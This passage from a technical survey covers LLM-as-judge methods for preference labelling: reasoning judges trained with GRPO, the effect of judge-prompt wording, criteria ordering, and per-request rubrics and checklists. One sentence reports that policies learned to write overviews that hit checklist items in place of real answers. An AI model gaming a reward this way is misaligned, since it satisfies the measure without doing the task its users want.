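Three projects from 2025 replaced or extended this with reinforcement learning. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the full sequence. It first used stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write reasoning that justified the known labels of about 8,700 pairs. It then trained a Qwen2.5 model to reproduce this reasoning and the label token by token, a step known as distillation.

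The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning on a larger set of pairs. For each pair, it wrote its own reasoning and gave a verdict without seeing the label. The reward was +1 if the verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise. The instructions told the judge to classify the request first. For a maths, code or knowledge question, it had to solve the problem itself before reading the answers critically. For a chat request, it had to write a weighted rubric and apply it.

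The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same pair. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, training strengthens or weakens it in proportion to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are over all attempts at that pair. Suppose the judge makes eight attempts and six reach the right verdict. With rewards of 1 and 0, each right attempt gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every value is zero and the pair teaches nothing. The judge therefore learns from pairs that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

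In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) skipped the imitation step and used no human labels. They made 22,000 pairs in which the worse answer was known in advance. For chat requests, the worse answer was a model's response to a distorted version of the request. For maths problems, it was an attempt with the wrong result. They then trained the Llama judges with GRPO, and the judges settled on about 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict. In one variant, the judge was rewarded only if it chose correctly with the answers shown in both orders.

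The third project, DeepSeek-GRM, has the judge write principles for each request, use them to criticise the answers, and score each answer from 1 to 10. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first sampled several judgements per request and trained the judge on the correct ones. They dropped requests that the judge always got right. For those it kept getting wrong, they told it which answer was better and asked for a critique that supported that verdict. Some of these critiques skipped the checking, especially on reasoning tasks, which was one reason to add reinforcement learning.

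None of these reward schemes measures whether the reasoning is sound. As Con-J's verdicts became more accurate, GPT-4o rated them as less consistent with the reasons given. In one maths example, the first answer was wrong and the second was right. Con-J's output described the first as "straightforward and accurate" and the second as also correct, then chose the second. The label was right, but the reasoning would not have helped a developer understand why.

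### How much the reasoning itself adds

Training on labelled pairs improves a judge even if it never reasons, so a trained reasoning judge's improvement could come from the training, the reasoning or both. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues trained the same 32B model on the same data to give only the verdict. On RewardBench, the original model scored 85.8 percent, the verdict-only judge 90.9 and the reasoning judge 91.4, so nearly all of the gain on that test came without reasoning. Across three benchmarks the reasoning judge led by more, 81.2 to 77.4, mainly because of a seven-point lead on one of them.

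Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison in March 2026 with pairwise judges built on Qwen3-8B:

| Qwen3-8B as judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Reasoning added about five points in both rows, and fine-tuning added about ten. After fine-tuning, reasoning cut the error rate nearly in half, from 10.0 to 5.2 percent. In a data set of 100,000 pairs, that would mean about 4,800 fewer wrong labels.

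But a label counts as "wrong" here if it differs from gpt-oss-120b's, and that model also supplied the reasoning for the small judge to imitate. The table shows that a small judge copies a large one better when it can reason, but not whether people would agree with either.

The imitation step mattered more than the reinforcement learning in this experiment. For judges that scored one answer at a time, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, corrected for chance, with 100 meaning identical scores. The 8B judge reached 89.3 with both steps and 86.0 with reinforcement learning alone. After imitation, reinforcement learning mainly fixed the output format. It reduced the share of outputs that ran on without stopping or had other faults from 5–10 percent to less than 1 percent. Policies trained using judges with similar agreement figures still differed greatly.

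### What the reasoning costs

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B scoring judge on reasoning of different lengths.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Each increase in reasoning effort takes roughly five times as many tokens. For 100,000 answers, the judge would write about 4 million tokens of reasoning at low effort and 98 million at high effort. The first increase adds 6.1 points and the second adds 3.4. Part of the low-effort judge's deficit may come from having less training data rather than from shorter reasoning, since it had about 125,000 examples and the other two had about 165,000.

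This looks much worse than the 1.8-fold increase that Jayarao and colleagues report. Their figure counts all the computation, including reading the request and both answers, which a judge has to do with or without reasoning. It is also a poor guide to waiting time, because a model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its reasoning tokens one at a time.

Training a reasoning judge is also expensive. Liu, Yu and colleagues needed about 10 hours on eight GPUs for one pass of imitation training over the data. Reinforcement learning took about 20 hours on 32 GPUs for every 100 steps, and the best judges came after 100 to 200 steps. They trained non-reasoning judges of up to 14B parameters but stopped at 8B for reasoning judges because of the cost.

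Developers can also run the judge many times on the same pair and combine the results. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores, which restores some of the fine differences that a single explanation removes. With 32 scores between 1 and 10, the total can fall anywhere from 32 to 320, so ties become rare. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, one pass agreed with the voters 64.7 percent of the time. With 32 passes and a second model to filter out poor critiques, agreement rose to 67.2 percent. J1's larger judge gained less than one point from 32 passes, on a test that combines such votes with pairs of checkable answers. Running that many passes on every pair in a large data set takes a lot of compute for a small gain, but it may be worthwhile for the pairs on which a first pass is undecided.

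### When a critique misleads the verdict

A written critique can also make a label worse. Because the verdict depends on the critique before it, the chance of verdict $v$ for a prompt $x$ is a sum over all the critiques $c$ that the judge might write:

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(v \mid c, x)$$

In a single run, the judge writes only one of the analyses it could have written. Suppose it analyses a pair correctly seven times in ten, invents an error in the better answer the other three times, and always gives the verdict that follows from its analysis. A single run then gives the wrong label 30 percent of the time. A majority vote over many runs would nearly always be right, but most pipelines don't run the judge many times on each pair.

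*RM-R1* contains a likely example of faulty reasoning before a verdict. When the trained judge compared two lists of sickle-cell symptoms, it gave accuracy the most weight and marked one list down for including vision loss, which it called untypical. That criticism is at least questionable, because retinal damage is a recognised complication of the disease and can cause vision loss. The paper nevertheless presents the example as a success. Because the judge wrote the criticism before its verdict, the verdict had to either follow from it or contradict it.

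*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that write a critique before each verdict, write one after it, or give the verdict alone. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, one criterion at a time. The researchers turned the verdicts into rewards, trained two small policies on them by reinforcement learning, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies. Writing the critique after the verdict gave the best policy in 12 of the 16 combinations of two policies, two judges and four tests.

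Nearly all of that advantage came from the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, for which critique-last was best or tied for best in all eight settings. In one of them, the policy scored 0.302 when the critique came first and 0.346 when it came last. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, critique-last was best or tied for best in only four of eight settings, and most differences were small. gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it may have worked out its verdict before starting its visible answer.

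Zhang and colleagues suggest anchoring as a possible explanation, meaning that an inaccurate critique sways a weak judge's verdict. Their results support this only in part. If critiques written first were the whole problem, dropping them should help as much as moving them to the end, but policies trained on verdicts alone beat the critique-first policies in only eight of the 16 settings. A critique written after the verdict can't change it, so the extra benefit of moving critiques to the end must come from the altered instructions or from chance variation between training runs. The experiment also used reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown the same effect with stored DPO pairs.

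### Which labels gain

J1 gives the clearest comparison by type of task, because Whitehouse and colleagues tested the same 70B Llama model before and after training it to reason. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as released. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly. In the last two rows, a pair counts as correct only if the judge was right with the responses in both orders.

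| Type of pair | Llama 70B before training | After J1 training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| One answer checkably correct | 65.7 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| Difficult knowledge, maths and code | 48.6 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| Instructions with several constraints | 52.2 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

The largest gain from training, 17 points, is on instructions such as "write one sentence of fewer than 15 words and include this term". A judge that answers immediately has to assess every constraint together, while one that reasons can count the words, look for the term and then decide. If a problem has a checkable answer, the reasoning judge can also solve it and compare its result with the one in the response.

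Training to reason added 0.4 points on the human votes. J1's training pairs contained no human preferences, which may partly explain the small gain, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, did no better at 65.7 percent. A 27B learned reward model that writes no reasoning reached 68.3 percent, slightly above DeepSeek-R1, with the advantage of 237,000 training pairs. For labels meant to predict such votes, examples of what people chose helped at least as much as a long analysis of the two answers.

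## How much does the wording of the judge prompt matter?

A longer and more careful judge prompt usually makes a capable judge only slightly more accurate. Wording has a larger effect on which kind of mistake the judge makes, and it matters most for pairs of responses that are close in quality and for criteria that a developer interprets unusually. Most of the evidence comes from general judge prompts, which stay the same for every request, rather than from rubrics that developers write for a single request.

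### The parts of a general judge prompt

A complete general prompt has six parts. The example wording here would suit an everyday chat assistant.

| Part | Example wording | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You compare two answers that an assistant wrote for a member of the public. | Whose needs count |
| Criteria | Judge accuracy, helpfulness and clarity. | Which qualities count |
| Definitions | A helpful answer does what the request asks, in the amount it asks for. | What each quality means |
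| Priority | If the criteria conflict, accuracy decides, then helpfulness, then clarity. | Which fault is worse |
| Score descriptions (for pointwise judging) | 5: no faults. 3: one fault that the user can work around. 1: unusable. | How much a fault costs |
| Output format | Give your reasons in two sentences, then the letter of the better answer in double square brackets. | Where the program finds the verdict |

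Developers often leave some of these out. Lee and colleagues' prompts for judging summaries had an introduction, optional worked examples, the text with its two summaries, and a closing line for the verdict. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) used a template for scoring one answer on one criterion, with a description for each score from 1 to 5.

A prompt with a single criterion needs no priority rule. But a pipeline that scores several criteria separately has to combine the scores, which puts the priority rule in the program instead of the prompt. *Tulu 3* averaged four scores, so an extra point for helpfulness made up for a lost point for truthfulness.

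Even the output format can lead to wrong labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. The judge had to fail any answer with follow-up questions and then set "criteria_met" to true or false. When an answer contained only follow-up questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, then wrote "true". OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna passed the same answer without giving a reason. Because the criterion is negative, "true" means that the answer has no follow-up questions, which makes it easy to enter the opposite value by mistake.

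### A vague and a careful criterion

How the prompt defines a good answer can change how the judge compares responses to the earlier request for two ocean animals. A vague criterion might be "Prefer the more helpful answer." A more careful one might be "Prefer the answer that does what the request asks, in the amount it asks for. Extra material counts against an answer unless the user would go wrong without it."

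A judge given the vague version can reasonably choose "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" because it is more comprehensive. The careful version makes the third animal a fault, so the judge chooses "Dolphin and shark" instead. The exception for necessary extra material matters for other requests, such as one for the two nearest pharmacies, where the user needs to know if one is closed.

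Now suppose the short answer were "Shark and goldfish". It has the right number of animals, but goldfish live in fresh water. The longer answer is accurate but lists too many animals. The careful definition of helpfulness doesn't specify which error is worse, so without a priority rule the judge's choice depends on its existing tendencies.

### Two prompts in the DPO paper

In an early demonstration from 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used two prompts to have GPT-4 compare summaries of Reddit posts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points. The concise prompt added a condition about leaving out unimportant or irrelevant details, and the sentence "A good summary is both precise and concise." They wrote the concise prompt because GPT-4, with the simple one, chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

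They then measured how often summaries from each of three sources beat those of a model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| Source of the summaries | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Starting model | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 13% | 12% | 17% |

DPO lost to PPO with the simple prompt but won with the concise prompt, as it did with human raters. The concise prompt also brought the starting model's figure closer to the human one, though the two still differed by 11 points.

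The wording hardly changed how often GPT-4 agreed with people on individual pairs. For the DPO summaries, they agreed on 70 percent of judgements with the simple prompt and 67 percent with the concise one. For the other two sources, agreement changed by one or two percentage points.

The two results are consistent because the win rate depends on the direction of the judge's errors, while the agreement rate depends only on their number. Suppose all the DPO figures describe the same 100 comparisons, and people preferred the DPO summary in 58 of them. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 disagreed with people on 30 comparisons and gave DPO 47 wins, so about 20 of the disagreements must have gone against DPO and about 10 in its favour. With the concise prompt, about 18 of the 33 disagreements went against DPO and about 15 in its favour. The concise prompt therefore made errors slightly more common but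 much less one-sided. One-sided errors are more harmful in preference data because they push the policy in the same direction.

Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main summary results. *β-DPO* (2024), which presents a later variant of the method, used the simple prompt for its summary comparisons. The two papers' win rates are therefore not directly comparable, even though GPT-4 was the judge in both.

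### Instructions and worked examples

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of wording on labels more systematically. They used PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 model, as the judge and compared its labels with human ones on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. They tested base instructions, which were essentially to say which answer was better, and detailed ones that resembled the guidelines human labellers receive. The table shows percentage agreement with the human labels.

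| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Base, two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Base, with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

The best prompt for each task raised agreement with human preferences over the base prompt by 1.9 points for summaries, 1.3 for helpfulness and 2.7 for harmlessness. Replacing PaLM 2 Large with the smallest PaLM 2 model had a much larger effect, lowering agreement on summaries from 78.0 to 62.7 percent.

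Detailed instructions helped the judge assess summaries but not helpfulness. Lee and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is the more complex task, so instructions help more. The benefits of reasoning and detailed instructions also overlapped. For helpfulness, reasoning added 1.3 points with the base prompt but only 0.2 with the detailed one.

Worked examples improved agreement only for harmlessness. With eight examples, agreement on summaries dropped from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. To check whether they had picked a bad example, the researchers ran ten trials, each with a different single example, and the best matched the result with no example at all. They suspect that the judge could already do the task and that the examples interfered.

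The 78 percent for summaries may still leave room for improvement. That is higher than the 73 to 77 percent of pairs on which people agree with each other in that data set, but Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on the easier pairs, where the labeller had been highly confident.

### From no instructions to a full rubric

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, ran a broader test with models that are now old. They took 34 quality criteria from eight data sets with human scores. The data sets covered summaries, conversations, stories, reasoning problems and general questions. The judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 5, under four levels of instruction:

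1. The researchers gave no prompt and used the model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text.
2. A generic prompt asked for the quality of the answer.
3. A specific prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", with no definition.
4. A full rubric added the definition and a description of each score, taken from the guidelines for the human annotators.

For levels 2 to 4, the researchers averaged 20 scores per answer. They then calculated the Pearson correlation with the human scores. This correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

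| Judge | No prompt | Generic | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | – | – | 0.266 |

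Naming the criterion in the judge prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation by 0.054, and adding the full rubric raised it by another 0.001. Llama 3 8B gained more from the rubric than from the criterion's name, but Phi-3 did worse with the rubric than with the name alone.

Murugadoss and colleagues attribute this to the judge's prior knowledge. A language model was trained on many texts that people praised as coherent or criticised as muddled, and its later training rewarded it for writing well. It therefore has a notion of "coherent" before it is given the judge prompt, and the word in the prompt mostly invokes that notion. A longer definition with the same meaning adds little. A weaker model may have a less settled notion, which would explain why Llama 3 8B did better when the prompt spelled out the scores.

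The results for perplexity support this explanation. On criteria about writing quality, human scores had a correlation of 0.51 with perplexity, which is calculated from the probability a model assigns to the text, and 0.44 with the scores the model gave when prompted.

The full rubric helped most when the criterion was less familiar. On two sets of stories, with criteria such as empathy and surprise, it raised the correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. On reasoning problems, the correlation rose from 0.349 to 0.392. On ordinary news summaries it rose only from 0.369 to 0.376, and on conversations it stayed at 0.426. For harmlessness, the generic prompt gave 0.486, naming the criterion gave 0.749, and the full rubric gave 0.928. This matches Qwen3 4B's gain from a rubric on safety pairs.

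A longer prompt sometimes made the scores worse. For "insightfulness", the correlation was 0.444 when the prompt gave only the criterion's name and 0.339 when it included the rubric. For logical correctness, the choice of judge mattered more than the instructions. A judge can follow an instruction to penalise logical errors only if it can find them. GPT-4 reached 0.68, while Llama 3 70B reached 0.34 and gave high scores to illogical answers.

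Correlation also doesn't show whether a change in wording raises or lowers all the scores together. If a stricter rubric lowers every score by one point, the correlation and the order of any two answers stay the same, so their label does too. But a pipeline that requires a minimum score for the chosen answer, as LLM-jp-4 does, would discard more pairs.

### Current reasoning models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that the 2024 finding largely holds for current reasoning models. They tested ten such models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, using judge prompts with three levels of detail. The shortest prompt gave only the task and the scale. The middle one added instructions and three or four examples. The longest also had scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

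In one task, the judges marked a model's answer to each of 600 difficult questions as right or wrong, with a verified correct answer provided. The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5 percent. Changing the level of detail in the prompt changed accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low made no significant difference.

The kind of error changed much more. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3 percent of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 percent with the longest. At the average error rate, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 questions. It would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones with the shortest prompt, compared with about 11 and 10 with the longest. Nine of the ten models were stricter with the longest prompt.

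Changing the level of detail in the judge prompt changed the verdict on 2.5 percent of all questions, but on 17.5 percent of the 47 most contested ones. Some of that is probably random variation, because changing only the reasoning effort flipped 13.5 percent of the contested verdicts in no consistent direction. Replacing the judge model flipped 36.5 percent of them.

The judges also rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. Chance-corrected agreement on sentiment stayed at about 0.96 however detailed the prompt was. On toxicity, where people agreed less with each other, agreement rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest.

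Much of that gain came from fixing a badly chosen scale. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. Longer prompts with clear score descriptions reduced the problem. For one judge, changing only the scale shifted the average toxicity rating by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

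These tasks are easier than most preference labelling. In the right-or-wrong task, the judge had a reference answer, and the researchers took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90 percent of their judge set-ups agreed. A mistake that nearly all the set-ups made would therefore count as correct. The experiment is good evidence that extra detail in the prompt rarely matters when the task is clear, but it didn't test choices between two open-ended answers.

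### The order of scores and criteria

The order of a prompt's parts can also affect scores. Xu and colleagues changed only the order of the score descriptions in each rubric. They used ten orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each of the five positions. A judge unaffected by position would choose the score in each position 20 percent of the time.

When judging news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b chose the first position 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. The larger gpt-oss-120b spread its choices almost evenly across positions.

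The order of the criteria mattered too. When one prompt covered several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Such shifts can change which answer a pipeline marks as chosen. The researchers ranked four answers per request by each judge's average score, once over the ten orders and once over ten runs in the standard order. The top answer differed on 15 to 41 percent of requests. For gpt-oss-120b, which labelled the LLM-jp-4 data, the range was 21 to 38 percent. Ties may explain part of this. The ten runs in the standard order are nearly identical, so their average is usually a whole number and two answers often share the top score. Averaging over different orders separates them.

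Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias, and turning the list into prose made the bias about a fifth stronger. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

Averaging over several random orders was the most effective remedy. Three orders gave about 70 percent of the improvement in correlation with human scores that ten orders gave, and five gave about 87 percent. The correlation improved mainly for judges with a strong bias, so a developer can check for one by testing a few orders on a small sample before running the judge three times on every answer.

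### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Developers can also automate the search for better wording with automatic prompt optimisation, in which an editor model rewrites the judge prompt and a program keeps the changes that improve some measure. The result depends on that measure. Measuring agreement with human labels means collecting those labels, so developers may be tempted to measure agreement among several judges instead, which requires only compute.

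Han and Kim tested how well agreement among judges works as a guide to rewriting rubrics. They used five current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings, and split each rubric into short clauses. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, sometimes with examples. Opus was given no human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of the other clauses.

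On news summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised chance-corrected agreement among the judges by 0.069, from 0.577. The control edits had almost no effect. But agreement with expert ratings did not improve. Han and Kim measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sources rank the items identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Tau changed by −0.007 (95 percent confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and on chat about set topics, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard they had set in advance.

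Clarifying an ambiguous clause can make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Suppose a rubric requires summaries to include "the important information". Some judges interpret this as the main event, while others also count its consequences. If the editor changes the clause to "the main event only", all five judges will agree more with each other, but if the experts also wanted the consequences, the judges will now share the wrong interpretation.

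The experiment also shows that most rewording makes little difference with current judges. Han and Kim tried six versions of the rubric for news summaries, including a complete rewrite and a set of prompts from an earlier paper, and agreement with the experts ranged only from 0.480 to 0.516. The exception was the medical conversations, where HealthBench's official grading prompt scored 0.062 lower than the plain annotation guideline on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both verdicts equal weight.

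Other methods do use human data. Han and Kim cite PReMISE, a 2026 method by Roy and colleagues that repairs rubrics using human preference pairs. Han and Kim recommend that developers use disagreement among judges to find ambiguous clauses, and a small set of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide which reading to write down.

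## Is it better to write criteria for each request?

Criteria written for a single request usually improve the judge's labels, as long as their author has seen good and bad answers to that request. When a model writes the criteria from the request alone, they can make the judge less accurate than it would be without any.

A general judge prompt is coarse because it has to suit every request in the data set. A summary of a lease should be complete, neutral and faithful to the document, but a joke should be short and surprising, and completeness would ruin it. The LLM-jp-4 prompt included both depth and creativity as criteria for every request, so the judge had to decide how much each one mattered each time.

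Developers can give the judge extra information, either a request-specific rubric (a list of criteria for that request only) or a reference answer. *RubricRAG* (2026) supports using request-specific rubrics. Judges separated good answers from bad ones better with rubrics that people had written for individual requests than with coarser rubrics or no rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a score

The judge checks an answer against each criterion, and a program adds up the weights. Zhang and colleagues give the usual formula for the score of an answer $y$ to a request $x$:

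$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The verdict $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ applies to the answer and 0 if not. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so an answer with every merit and no faults scores 1.

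Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a lease, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the rent and the length of the lease | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| States the notice period | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses words that a tenant would understand | 2 | Yes | No |
| Includes an obligation that is not in the lease | −3 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

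The positive weights add up to 10. Answer A scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7 and answer B scores (5 + 3 − 3)/10 = 0.5, so A becomes the chosen answer. Without the penalty, B would score 0.8 and be chosen instead. A wins only if the penalty is more than 1 point. The answers and the judge's findings are the same in every case, so the weights are part of the definition of good output.

Both answers' scores are divided by the same number, so the division doesn't affect which one wins. It puts scores for different requests on a common scale, which lets a pipeline apply one minimum score gap to all of them.

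Yes-or-no verdicts often leave two answers with the same score. Zhang and colleagues also had judges rate answers on each criterion from 0 to 10, which reduced ties in all eight settings. Policies trained on the ratings by reinforcement learning did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the ratings were not consistently more accurate. In a DPO pipeline, fewer ties would mean more usable pairs.

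### Checklists in a DPO pipeline

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a full DPO pipeline on criteria written for each request. They took 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had Qwen2.5 72B write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each one.

They tried two ways of writing the checklists. In the direct method, the model saw only the request. In the candidate-based method, it also saw answers from four smaller models of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared the two checklists by hand for 50 requests, they preferred the candidate-based one 56 percent of the time and the direct one 38 percent.

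The labelling then had four steps:

1. The policy, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, wrote two answers to each request.
2. The 72B model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, 25 times over, and the pipeline averaged the scores. If a program could check the item exactly, such as whether a word appears, the pipeline averaged its result with the judge's.
3. The weighted average over all items decided which answer was chosen.
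4. The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item.

They also trained the same policy on labels from two learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and on labels from the same 72B judge given a nearly identical prompt without the checklist. The first three tests in the table measure how well a model follows instructions with explicit constraints, and the last two measure general chat quality.

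| Source of the DPO labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

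The judge's labels made the policy worse on all five tests without checklists and better on all five with them. No other source of labels improved the policy on every test. The paper's title still claims too much, because Skywork's labels gave better results on both tests of general chat.

On one translation request, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish sentence and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. When it had to answer checklist questions about whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave the correct sentence 95.2 and the jumble 0.

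Checklist scores were less accurate than Skywork on RewardBench, the usual measure. They picked the better answer in 80.7 percent of the hard chat pairs, compared with 89.9 percent for Skywork, and in 71.4 percent of the safety pairs, compared with 93.0 percent. Viswanathan and colleagues do not offer the method as a substitute for safety training. A judge that does worse on a mixed test can still give better training labels if it accurately judges the skill the policy needs to learn, which here is mostly attending to every part of an instruction.

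How the checklists were written mattered as much as having them. Direct checklists, which are written from the request alone, left the policy at 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below its starting score, and at 72.8 on FollowBench. The researchers suggest that these checklists tend to repeat the request, so they give an already well-trained policy little new information.

In early experiments, some policies learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, presumably because an overview touches on many checklist items. Although the system was designed to work without general criteria, the researchers responded by adding one to every checklist, at the maximum weight. It required the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suited the context.

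The method also takes a lot of compute. Scoring took 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs with 25 scores per item. Using five scores per item cut this to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### Vague and redundant criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, measured how much harm a badly written rubric can do. GPT-4o wrote rubrics and then used them to judge pairs of responses from two datasets. One was JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and the other was a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

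| Rubric | JudgeBench | Human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written from the request and eight sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Refined, weights corrected for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Rubrics written from the request alone lowered GPT-4o's score by about 12 points on both sets, to below 50 percent on JudgeBench. Llama 3.1 405B's JudgeBench score dropped even more, from 57.4 to 41.5 percent. Shen and colleagues attribute the drops to generic criteria that distract the judge.

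A vague criterion such as "the summary is accurate" often fails to separate two answers, because both seem to meet it. So when more than two of eight sample answers satisfy a criterion, the refinement method has the model split it into narrower ones. For the lease, "accurate" might become "gives the correct deposit" and "says who pays for repairs". The process repeats until the method has rejected 15 proposed criteria, and the average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

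A redundant criterion is a problem because it counts the same merit twice. Suppose the lease rubric also contained "Tells the tenant how far ahead to announce a move", with a weight of 3. This repeats the notice period criterion, so B gets credit for it twice. The positive weights now add up to 13, and A scores 7/13 = 0.54 while B scores 8/13 = 0.62, which flips the label from A to B.

Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of a wrong label that shows why extra criteria help only if they differ. In the simplest case, with $m$ equally useful criteria, it is

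$$P(\text{wrong label}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}\right)$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better answer, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. The last fraction works like a count of independent criteria. Twenty criteria with uncorrelated errors count as 20. If the correlation is 0.1 they count as 6.9, and if it is 0.5 they count as only 1.9. Doubling the list to 40 would then raise the count to just 1.95.

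The method first removes criteria that largely repeat others. It then uses unlabelled answers to estimate which of the remaining criteria tend to be correlated, and reduces their combined weight. This correction added 3.3 points on JudgeBench over equal weights, while weights a language model assigned by its own estimate of importance added 2.4.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the sample answers, half of which were written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3 percent, 6.7 points better than judging without a rubric but 11 points below the best result. Shen and colleagues think GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning. A simpler possibility is that Gemini more often had the right answer, which then reached the judge through the rubric.

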